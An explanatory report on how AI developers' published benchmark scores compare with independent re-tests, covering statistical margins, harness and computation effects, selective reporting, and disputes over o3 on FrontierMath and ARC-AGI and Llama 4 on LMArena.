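# How AI companies' capability claims have held up under independent testing

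## What is a capability claim, and what does it take to check one?

A capability claim is a company's public statement that its artificial intelligence (AI) system can do something. Companies make such claims at nearly every model launch, and customers, investors and regulators often read them before anyone outside the company has tested the system. Outsiders later test some of these systems, and their results do not always match the company's. What a mismatch means depends on the kind of claim the company made, the evidence it offered and the kind of test the outsiders ran.

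### Scores, demonstrations and measured benefits

Most claims about reasoning, mathematics and coding are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A typical benchmark, GPQA Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates get 65% of them right, while skilled non-experts with access to the web get 34%. If a company announces that its model scored 85% on GPQA Diamond, that score is self-reported. A score is independent if an organisation that did not build the model ran the same test.

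A company that reports its own model's score usually gives only the number, the name of the test and perhaps a footnote. Epoch AI, a research organisation that also runs benchmarks, notes that testers often do not report the prompt (the instructions to the model) or the temperature (a setting for how random its word choices are). Margins of error are also rare, though *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) named the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a recent exception. Miller works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

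A demonstration is an example of the system's work, such as a video of an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) booking a trip, or a proof that a model found. It rarely comes with a count of failed attempts, so a viewer cannot tell a system that succeeds nine times in ten from one that succeeds once in fifty. *About Vals*, the testing company Vals AI's description of itself, lists cherry-picked examples among the faults of benchmarks that model developers produce or run themselves. Mathematics is a partial exception, because specialists can check a proof line by line and one correct proof is enough to establish the result.

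A measured benefit is a claim that a system helped the people who used it, for example that pupils learned more with an AI tutor or that programmers finished sooner with an AI assistant. Checking it requires comparing people who have the system with people who don't. They should be assigned at random, because people who choose to use a new tool differ from those who do not. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, ran a randomised controlled trial of this kind with experienced open-source programmers, and 3Blue1Brown's *METR* lists it among METR's main work. The methods are not yet settled, and NIST, the US government's standards institute, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the gain that an AI system gives its users.

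### Who checks, and why

Companies have commercial reasons to want high scores. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, has seen organisations announce scores on its tests to promote product launches and to raise money for start-ups. The incentive can reverse for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, because a high score may count against releasing the model.

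Several outside organisations run their own tests, though they differ in who funds them and how much access companies give them. Epoch AI runs mathematics, science and coding benchmarks under documented settings. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, makes the ARC-AGI puzzles and certifies models' scores on unpublished versions. METR's work includes estimating the time horizons of leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Artificial Analysis, a San Francisco company, has benchmarked more than 500 models. Vals AI, also a company, bases its tests on the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors.

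Some governments also test models through their own institutes, of which the British and American ones matter most here. The UK's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 and part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has studied more than 30 leading systems, including their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), leads US evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

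### What goes into a score

The same model can score quite differently on the same benchmark depending on the harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that sets its tools, its memory and how its answers are collected. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness alone changes the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. ARC Prize may report results on its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, under two harnesses, which it labels separately. One is a minimal interface that is the same for every company, and the other uses the company's own features for managing long conversations.

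Reasoning effort is a setting for how much computation a model spends thinking before it answers. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice at the top of its GPQA Diamond results, with 96.3% at one effort setting and 96.1% at another. Scores that high leave little room for extra thinking to help. On a test that is hard for the model, computation can make a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes a test of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 private puzzles. The model scored 75.7% within the contest's cost limit and 87.5% using 172 times the computation, according to Chollet, as quoted by Willison (2024). Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only the second won't know how much computation it required.

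Another choice is how many attempts the model gets. Artificial Analysis generally scores the first attempt (pass@1). A company can instead let the model answer many times and submit the most common answer (majority voting). If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, the majority of five attempts will be right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85%. Epoch AI names majority voting as one way a developer could inflate a GPQA score, although it found no evidence of this in the models it checked. Averaging the scores from repeated runs, by contrast, makes a score steadier without raising it.

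Finally, a tester can use a held-out set, meaning questions kept from model developers. Vals AI, for example, scores models on privately held questions. This is meant to prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The questions are hard to keep completely secret because a tester usually has to send them through the developer's own servers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree to retain no data, but still calls its main held-out set "semi-private" because it expects some leakage over time.

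### Three ways to check a claim

An exact re-run repeats the company's test with the same model, questions and settings. If the independent score is lower by more than chance would explain, the company's number is in doubt. The company may have made a mistake, omitted a setting from its report or published its luckiest run. But the model may still have the ability, and the fault may lie in the independent test. Epoch AI found several faults of this kind when it ran openly available models through different hosting services. Some services cut answers short, some returned errors that were counted as wrong answers, and the reasoning-effort setting never reached one service, so an OpenAI model scored the same at all three levels. Strict marking can also lower scores. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's runs, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it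 did not put its answers in the required format.

Exact re-runs are also less common than one might expect, because the tester needs settings that the company may not have published. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI believes the settings differed, but it could not identify the cause without a record of Anthropic's settings.

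Passing an exact re-run shows fairly little about a model's ability. A model that saw the questions in training will do just as well for an outsider as for the company, and any errors in the marking will recur. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a benchmark that accepted "$5" as an answer but marked "5 dollars" wrong. In another case, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place after researchers revised the benchmark.

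A common-setup test runs many companies' models on one test under the same settings, which may differ from those each company used. Artificial Analysis, for example, gives every model the same style of instructions, with no worked examples. If a model scores lower than its company reported, that suggests the company's score depended on its own setup, but it does not make the published number false. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers, between its own programming interface and the generic one that many testers use. A reader choosing between two models needs equal conditions, but a uniform setup may not show how much a model can do at its best. That requires good elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training or computation to get a model to show its full ability.

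A new-task test checks the claimed ability on fresh tasks or in real use. A failure casts doubt on what the reported score was taken to mean, though the score itself may be accurate. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* reports that models that do well on GSM-8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, do significantly worse when researchers alter the questions. The original scores were real, but they were poor evidence of general skill at arithmetic problems. The Decoder reports a starker case from ARC-AGI-3, whose tasks are small interactive games. With a hand-built harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the first result owed a lot to the people who built the harness.

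Fresh tasks may be harder, however, in which case a lower score is weak evidence of contamination or overfitting. ARC Prize allows for this when it verifies outside submissions. The public puzzles in its first benchmark are easier than the hidden ones, so it accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the two scores. In its second benchmark, the two sets are closely matched in difficulty, so it accepts a gap of only up to 3 points.

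Testers can seldom exactly repeat a demonstration or a study that measured a benefit. The company may not have published the prompts behind a demonstration, and a teaching study can't be repeated with the same pupils because they have already had the lesson. Checking these claims therefore depends mostly on the new-task test.

### How large a gap can be chance

Suppose that a model's true success rate on questions like those in GPQA Diamond is 85%. The test contains only 198 such questions, so the score will land somewhat above or below 85% by luck. The standard error measures this scatter. For questions marked right or wrong it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of questions:

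√(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points.

The 95% confidence interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, therefore runs from about 80% to 90%. The simple formula for the standard error assumes that the questions are independent. In the reading test DROP, where several questions concern the same passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the simple one.

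The gap between two models' scores is affected by chance in both. If the chance errors in the two scores were unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.6 points, and only a gap of more than 7 points could be distinguished from chance. But the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong, so some of the error is shared. If their marks on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, Miller's formula for paired scores reduces the standard error of the gap to 2.5 points and the threshold to 5. By that standard, the top three models in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results for September 2026 are tied. They scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a spread of less than two questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

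In an exact re-run, the questions are identical, so the remaining luck lies in the model's answers, which vary from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing test results, warns that a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, the randomness of the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance in a score. If the same share applies to the 85% model on GPQA Diamond, two single runs could differ by up to 5.7 points without giving grounds for suspicion. If the outside tester averages 16 runs, as Epoch AI does for most models on this test, the margin shrinks to about 4.2 points. Most of the remaining margin comes from the randomness in the company's single run, which the tester's extra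 runs cannot reduce. This is consistent with Epoch AI's own experiments, in which average scores for one OpenAI model ranged from 74% to 80% as the prompt and temperature varied. Epoch AI saw variation of that size even without changing the implementation.

As a rule of thumb, then, a re-run within five points of a company's GPQA Diamond score is weak evidence either way about whether the company exaggerated. Miller calculated that two models must truly differ by 13.2 points on a 198-question test for a single run of each to reveal the difference 80% of the time, or by 7.5 points if each model answers every question ten times. Detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 1,000 questions, even with no randomness in the answers, so a re-run of GPQA Diamond would usually miss a 3-point overstatement.

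## How far are companies' own scores from independent ones on average?

Averaging over many models can reveal smaller overstatements than a single re-run can, because chance errors tend to cancel out. In data from two projects, companies' scores average about one percentage point above independent ones on GPQA Diamond and about five points above them across 15 benchmarks.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

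For each of eight developers, Epoch AI took the model that had scored highest in Epoch's own GPQA Diamond tests and compared that score with the published one. Mistral's model came out in July 2024 and the other seven in 2025.

| Model | Developer | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Gap (points) | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
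| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | Mistral | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Mistral did not report a GPQA score for its model, so Epoch AI used a third-party evaluator's figure that Mistral had endorsed. That row therefore doesn't test Mistral's own reporting.

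For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap by the standard error of its own score. A ratio beyond 1.96 in either direction would have counted as statistically significant. No ratio went beyond 1, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

The test was weak for any single model, though. The gap had to be 3.9 points for Grok 4 and 6.3 points for Claude Opus 4.1 to be statistically significant. If a company had overstated its score by 3 points and the standard error was 2.7, the test would have detected it about one time in five.

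The gaps are more informative together. Their mean is +0.7 points, or +1.1 without Mistral, and six of the seven self-reported scores are above Epoch AI's. Those seven gaps also lie close to one another, with a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. The likely reason is that Epoch AI's standard errors include the luck of which questions are in the test, and the companies' models answered the same questions. A 95% interval for the average gap, based on the scatter of the seven, is

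1.1 ± 2.45 × 1.0/√7, or about 0.2 to 2.1 points.

This suggests that companies slightly overstate their scores on GPQA Diamond, although seven models are not many. Adding Mistral back widens the interval to −0.7 to +2.0, which includes zero.

Because the comparison uses one top model per developer, it leaves out at least one large mismatch. Claude Opus 4.1 represents Anthropic, so the comparison omits Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 10 points lower in Epoch AI's runs than in Anthropic's announcement. Some of the agreement may also come from how testers work. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, people who run openly available models through outside hosting services have to experiment a lot when trying to reproduce known scores. A tester who keeps adjusting the setup until the scores match will report fewer mismatches. This could apply to models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen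 3.

### 194 pairs across 15 benchmarks

*Close, But How Close?* (2026) covers many more tests. Sam Donahue, a fellow of the AI safety research programme SPAR, carried out the project, which focused on how far Chinese models trail American ones. He found 194 cases in which a company and an outside evaluator had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The companies' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.51 to 6.55.

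SPAR's *How We Built This* uses 5,031 scores from Artificial Analysis, 353 from Epoch AI (about half of them the developers' own) and 2,315 from LLM Stats, a site that collects self-reported results. The three sources often use different names for the same model, so a language model grouped the names and gave each match a confidence level. If the confidence was below 0.85, the language model repeated the comparison three times, and the match passed only if all three answers agreed. The same procedure matched benchmark names, where it had to distinguish, for example, between the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a high-school mathematics competition.

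Donahue then graded each pair Gold, Silver or Bronze. In a Gold pair, the model, the benchmark version and the test method all match. In a Silver pair, one of these is uncertain. In a Bronze pair, the two testers are known to have used different methods, so a gap is poor evidence of exaggeration. Donahue also set aside gaps more than three standard deviations from a benchmark's average as possible data errors.

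His own audit found 27 problems with this method. The most serious include a bias towards reasoning models when a model has several variants, rough rules for putting scores on one scale, and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers. A single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the verification, so its mistakes could push many pairs in the same direction. The project's pages are also inconsistent about the average gap. *How We Built This* gives a Chinese model's GPQA Diamond scores, 83.7% from the developer and 83.5% from Artificial Analysis, and describes the 0.2-point gap as typical of the overall average. That fits Epoch AI's results on the same test but not an average of 5.0 points.

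The individual gaps also vary widely. If Donahue calculated his interval by resampling the 194 pairs one at a time, its width implies a standard deviation of

(6.55 − 3.51) / (2 × 1.96) × √194 ≈ 11 points.

A minority of the gaps are large and pull the average up, so the typical gap is probably smaller than 5 points.

The gaps did not differ significantly between American and Chinese companies. The p-value is 0.29 on the project's home page and 0.13 on Donahue's "About" page, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the gaps vary so much that a 2-point difference between the two countries could easily have gone undetected.

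### Why the two averages differ

Testers have many more choices to make when testing agents than when running GPQA Diamond, where they choose little beyond the prompt and the sampling settings. The choice of harness alone can change an agent's score by more than 10 points. Some tests also need a second language model to grade the answers or play a customer, and the choice of that model affects the result. The set of tasks can vary too, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble.

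Companies also change their own methods between launches. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how OpenAI's reporting on AIME changed. OpenAI used the majority vote of 64 attempts for o1 and of 8 attempts for o3. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped voting and let the model use tools. When a company chooses settings to suit its model, its score will tend to be higher than that of an outsider who tests every model with the same setup. Most of the independent scores available to Donahue came from Artificial Analysis, which uses a common setup. Much of the 5-point average gap may therefore exist because companies elicit better performance from their models, and it probably overstates how often they publish scores that could not be reproduced with their own settings.

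A multiple-choice format does not guarantee agreement, however. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, scored 63.7% under one harness and 48.8% under another. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a Gemini model that scored 71.8% on MMLU according to Google and 65.22% according to outside researchers. Because of discrepancies like these, Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, set up a leaderboard that tests models under a common setup with standard prompts. Epoch AI thinks the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple tests, though it used to matter more. The average gap of one point on GPQA Diamond may therefore hold only for recent models on simple tests.

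Data errors may also explain part of the difference. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LLM Stats lists 84.7% and Artificial Analysis lists 98.9%. The independent score is 14 points higher, which more likely reflects a different setup or a faulty record than OpenAI understating the model's performance.

### How many scores have a second source?

That example comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Its data came mainly from the shared database that Batzner and colleagues describe. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party.

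Most of the single-source results come from outsiders testing models for which the database has no company score, so it does not follow that 98% of companies' claims go unchecked. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the database covers 401 models but has company scores for only 18, and outsiders had tested 12 of those 18. Agent benchmarks have the largest share of results that come only from the developer, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The database is also incomplete. It has only OpenAI's own result for GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, although Epoch AI runs that benchmark itself and gives priority to leading models.

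When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the paper's threshold of 5% in 94 of 181 cases (52%). The paper also gives a much lower figure, 7.2%, but that is a share of all the combinations with more than one source. There are about 900 of these, and many seem to have no metric in common between sources.

Even the 52% doesn't measure how often companies exaggerate, because some of these disagreements are between two outsiders and the threshold doesn't account for chance. The matching software also made errors, identifying only 77.4% of benchmark names correctly in a sample of 200. One of the paper's examples is a 41-point gap on MMLU-Pro between Hugging Face's and Arcadia Impact's scores for "Llama 3.2". Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones.

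Most scores in the database come with little information about how they were produced. For 180 combinations with results from both the company and an outsider, Reuel and colleagues checked for basic settings such as temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these settings on average, and companies' entries included none. Some companies may have published settings that are missing from the database.

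Knowing the test settings does not guarantee matching scores either. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks using public records from HELM, Stanford's testing project. On one benchmark, the same instructions selected different examples than in the original run because the order of the rows in the data had changed. On another, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, which had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and a low score. On a third, about 92% of the individual marks agreed between the two runs.

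Companies seldom include outside tests in their own reports. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examines a sample of 40 technical reports on openly available models, only 8 of which included any third-party evaluation. In 22 reports, at least some of the rival models' scores came from other publications, so the models may not have been tested under the same conditions. Another 8 reports described re-running the rival models under one setup. Language models classified the reports, and no human has checked the results, though software confirmed that each supporting quotation was in the report. The sample excludes models without a linked paper, which are the least documented.

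### Which claims get checked?

The averages for checked scores apply to unchecked ones only if the two groups are alike, and they may not be, partly because companies choose which scores to publish. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5% in only one model's announcement. *GardenBench* points out that this lets a company publish only the tests on which its model does well. Repeating a published test exactly cannot expose this selection, because every published score may be accurate.

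A missing score doesn't prove a bad result, though. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no MMLU or MATH-500 score for GPT-5.6, and Anthropic none for Claude Opus 5. The strongest models already do so well on these tests that the scores hardly distinguish them. The paper adds that a company may leave out a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

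*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for signs of this selection by estimating models' general ability twice, once from nine benchmarks on which at least one leading company had published a score and once from ten on which none had. If companies favoured flattering tests, or trained their models to do well on them, the first estimate should be higher. The paper found no statistically significant evidence of this, but with so few benchmarks it could have missed a modest effect. It also counted a benchmark as one that companies optimise for even if only one company had ever reported a score on it, which would make any difference harder to detect.

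A company can also choose among its results on a single test. In the earlier example of a model that answers 85% of GPQA Diamond correctly, scores from repeated runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If a company ran the test five times and published the best score, that score would be expected to overstate the model's average by 1.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points.

Outside testers also choose which claims to check. Epoch AI started with GPQA Diamond partly because it was convenient to run, and it relies on other organisations for tests that are too expensive to run itself. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the extra cost of agent tests. Checks therefore tend to concentrate on cheap, simple tests, where company and outside scores seem to agree best. But surprising claims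 also attract testers, as OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 did, and mismatches get more attention, so lists of famous cases are likely to make companies look worse than they are. For agent benchmarks, the lack of outside scores is probably the bigger problem, and the average gap among unchecked claims may well exceed 5 points.

### How a forecaster might discount a launch score

Suppose a company announces that its new model scored 80% on a test of coding agents, and the best independent score so far is 70%. A forecaster wants to predict the score an outside tester will get. Assume the claim resembles Donahue's pairs, gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 11, and the forecaster knows nothing else about the company or the test.

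The best guess for the independent score is then 75%, so half of the apparent 10-point improvement disappears. The model will still beat the record if the company's score is less than 10 points too high. The probability of that is

Φ((10 − 5) / 11) ≈ 0.68,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The real chance is probably somewhat higher than two in three, because in a right-skewed distribution most gaps are smaller than the average.

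If the 70% had also been a company's own figure, both scores would need the same discount, so the expected improvement would stay at 10 points. The uncertainty would be larger because either score could be off. If the two gaps are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 11 × √2, or about 15.6 points, and the new model has about a 74% chance of really being better. Forecasters who plot progress over time should therefore avoid comparing a new self-reported score with an old independent one.

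The same announcement would be much more trustworthy on GPQA Diamond. The seven self-reported scores in Epoch AI's comparison suggest an independent score of about 79%, with a 95% range of roughly 76% to 81%. That range is somewhat too narrow because the seven models do not include a case like Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The discount should also shrink as scores approach 100%. Taking 5 points off a score of 96% would more than double the model's error rate, from 4% to 9%. One alternative is to discount the odds of a correct answer. Going from 80% to 75% cuts those odds by a quarter, from 4:1 to 3:1. The same cut takes a score of 96% from 24:1 to 18:1, or 94.7%, a discount of 1.3 points. This rule is an assumption, and we can't tell from Donahue's average whether real gaps shrink this way.

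## What happened to the best-known claims about reasoning?

The best-known disputes about reasoning claims involve gaps far larger than the averages of one to five points. In most of the main cases from 2025, outsiders tested a different system because the company had not released the one that produced its number. Three earlier cases had other causes, including faulty scoring code and a flattering comparison with human exam candidates.

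### OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model could solve just over a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of original math problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* gives the score as 25.2% and the previous best as 2%. A model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer.

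OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch AI tested it within days and found a score of about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs and could only list possible reasons for the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* names a more powerful harness, more computation and a different set of questions. OpenAI had used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version, while Epoch AI used 290 from the version of February 2025. Harder additions could have lowered the score, but only so far. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the newer set still contained those 45 problems, solving them and failing everything else would have given o3

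45 / 290 ≈ 15.5%.

Chance doesn't explain the gap either, since 15 points is about four standard errors for sets of this size. So most of the gap probably came from the computation, the harness and the model itself.

OpenAI had been fairly open about the computation. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said at the launch that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Epoch AI's test harness allowed much less computation. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold, to 1 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per problem, because models were increasingly running into it. The increase implies a limit of about 100,000 tokens when Epoch AI tested o3.

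OpenAI replied that it had tuned the released o3 for speed. According to BusinessGhana, the December results had also included a lower score, which matched Epoch AI's, so Epoch AI's test does not refute the 25% score. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the original test exactly, because the company never released the preview model. But Epoch AI's test did show that the model customers got did not score 25% under ordinary conditions.

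A change of model is a weaker explanation for the gap in scores for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released at the end of January 2025. OpenAI said at the launch that o3-mini, using a Python tool and high reasoning effort, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems at the first attempt. Epoch AI's figure was 11%. OpenAI's announcement called the 32% provisional and also gave a score of about 9% without tools. Epoch AI's harness lets models run Python too, so access to the tool cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of questions cannot be the whole explanation either, because 32% of 180 problems is about 58, and solving 58 of 290 problems would still give a score of 20%. The most likely cause is that OpenAI's internal harness, which customers couldn't buy, got much more out of the same model.

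Some critics suspected a simpler cause, since OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see most of its problems and solutions. OpenAI and Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. Epoch AI later checked whether a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro, did better on the problems OpenAI had access to. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the main set (Tiers 1–3), the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI held and 42% of the rest. But on the hardest set (Tier 4), it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI had held back the solutions to only 53 problems in the main set, so the check could have missed an advantage of less than about 15 percentage points. The result is also not direct evidence about o3.

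Both of the disputed o3 scores also came from a flawed version of the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version after an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones. Such errors can lower scores. In an earlier correction, Epoch AI found a fault in the marking software for one Tier 4 problem, and five OpenAI models gained a point when it re-marked their old answers. Both o3 scores therefore probably understated the model's mathematical ability somewhat.

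Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the second version, while their ranking stayed similar. A chart that combines old and new scores will therefore show some apparent progress that comes from error correction. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 of the old version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on those tiers in the new version and 88% on Tier 4.

The newest models are close to the maximum score. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% for that model on Tier 4. The private part of Tier 4 now has 41 problems, so Astra missed one. The announcement lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8%, or 36 of 41, which matches Epoch AI's 88%, but OpenAI may have taken that figure from Epoch AI's leaderboard instead of measuring it separately. OpenAI also reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which tends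 to favour models tested at many settings, because a single lucky answer adds 2.4 points on a test this small.

### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

In December 2024, the preview of o3 produced another well-known pair of scores, this time from an outside tester. ARC Prize measured 75.7% and 87.5% on its private puzzles and presented the results together with OpenAI.

OpenAI had chosen the levels of computation behind the two scores. o3 made 6 attempts at each puzzle at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize now uses the prices of a later OpenAI model to estimate the cost, at $26 and $4,560 per puzzle. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the successor benchmark, gives much higher estimates of $200 and $20,000. ARC Prize paid people about $5 per puzzle.

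ARC Prize tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got much lower scores than the preview's. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. At medium effort, it returned no answer for 7 of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well below the preview's cheaper run.

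High effort might have closed more of the gap, but in that test the model returned answers to only 37 puzzles, of which 82% were correct. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first were more often right, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones the model also failed at weaker settings. The 82% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the model's accuracy across all the puzzles.

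OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, had less computation available, and had been adapted for chat and other products. Training may also have mattered, because OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles but said it had not trained the released model directly on the benchmark. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles are meant for training, and the preview did nearly as well on the private puzzles as on a separate public test set (75.7% against 82.8% at the lower level of computation). Practice on the format may still have helped, but ARC Prize could not say how much when it published the preview's scores, because it had not tested a version without that training.

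The December claim was true of a system that customers could not buy. The released o3 was still the best publicly available model ARC Prize had tested on ARC-AGI-1, where typical reasoning models scored only about 30%. But o3 scored below 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Later products scored higher than the preview. OpenAI reports 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-6 Astra, though on ARC-AGI-3 the same model gets 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The preview's scores were off by more than 20 points as a prediction of OpenAI's next product, but they were a good guide to what models would be able to do within two years.

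### Llama 4 on the LMArena leaderboard

LMArena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley as Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. As Willison (2025) explains in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the site turns these votes into Elo scores like those of chess players. Under the usual Elo formula, a model with a lead of d points should win a share of

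1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of its contests. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points is barely better than a coin toss.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, appeared in second place on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because the model they had downloaded did not seem that good. The leaderboard entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a different version from the one Meta had released.

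LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests and adding the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it came 32nd. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised to please human voters. It also changed its rules, which had not specifically forbidden customised versions. Meta told The Verge that the entry was optimised for chat and that it experiments with many variants, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Meta's launch announcement did call the entry an experimental chat version, but a reader could easily miss that label and assume the ranking applied to the downloadable model. Meta also denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

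Weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one entry. LMArena let companies test unreleased variants privately and publish only the scores they liked. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4's release. They also found that makers of closed models received 61.4% of the data from users' votes, which those companies could use to train models for the leaderboard. The Decoder reports that 205 of the 243 models studied had disappeared from the contests without explanation.

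Private testing can inflate a score through luck alone. If a company enters 27 equally good variants and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 14 points, the highest-scoring one would be expected to score about 28 points above its true level. That would make it appear to win 54% of the time against an equally good model. The 14-point figure is based on one score in the dispute, which had a 95% margin of error, or about two standard deviations, of 27 points either way.

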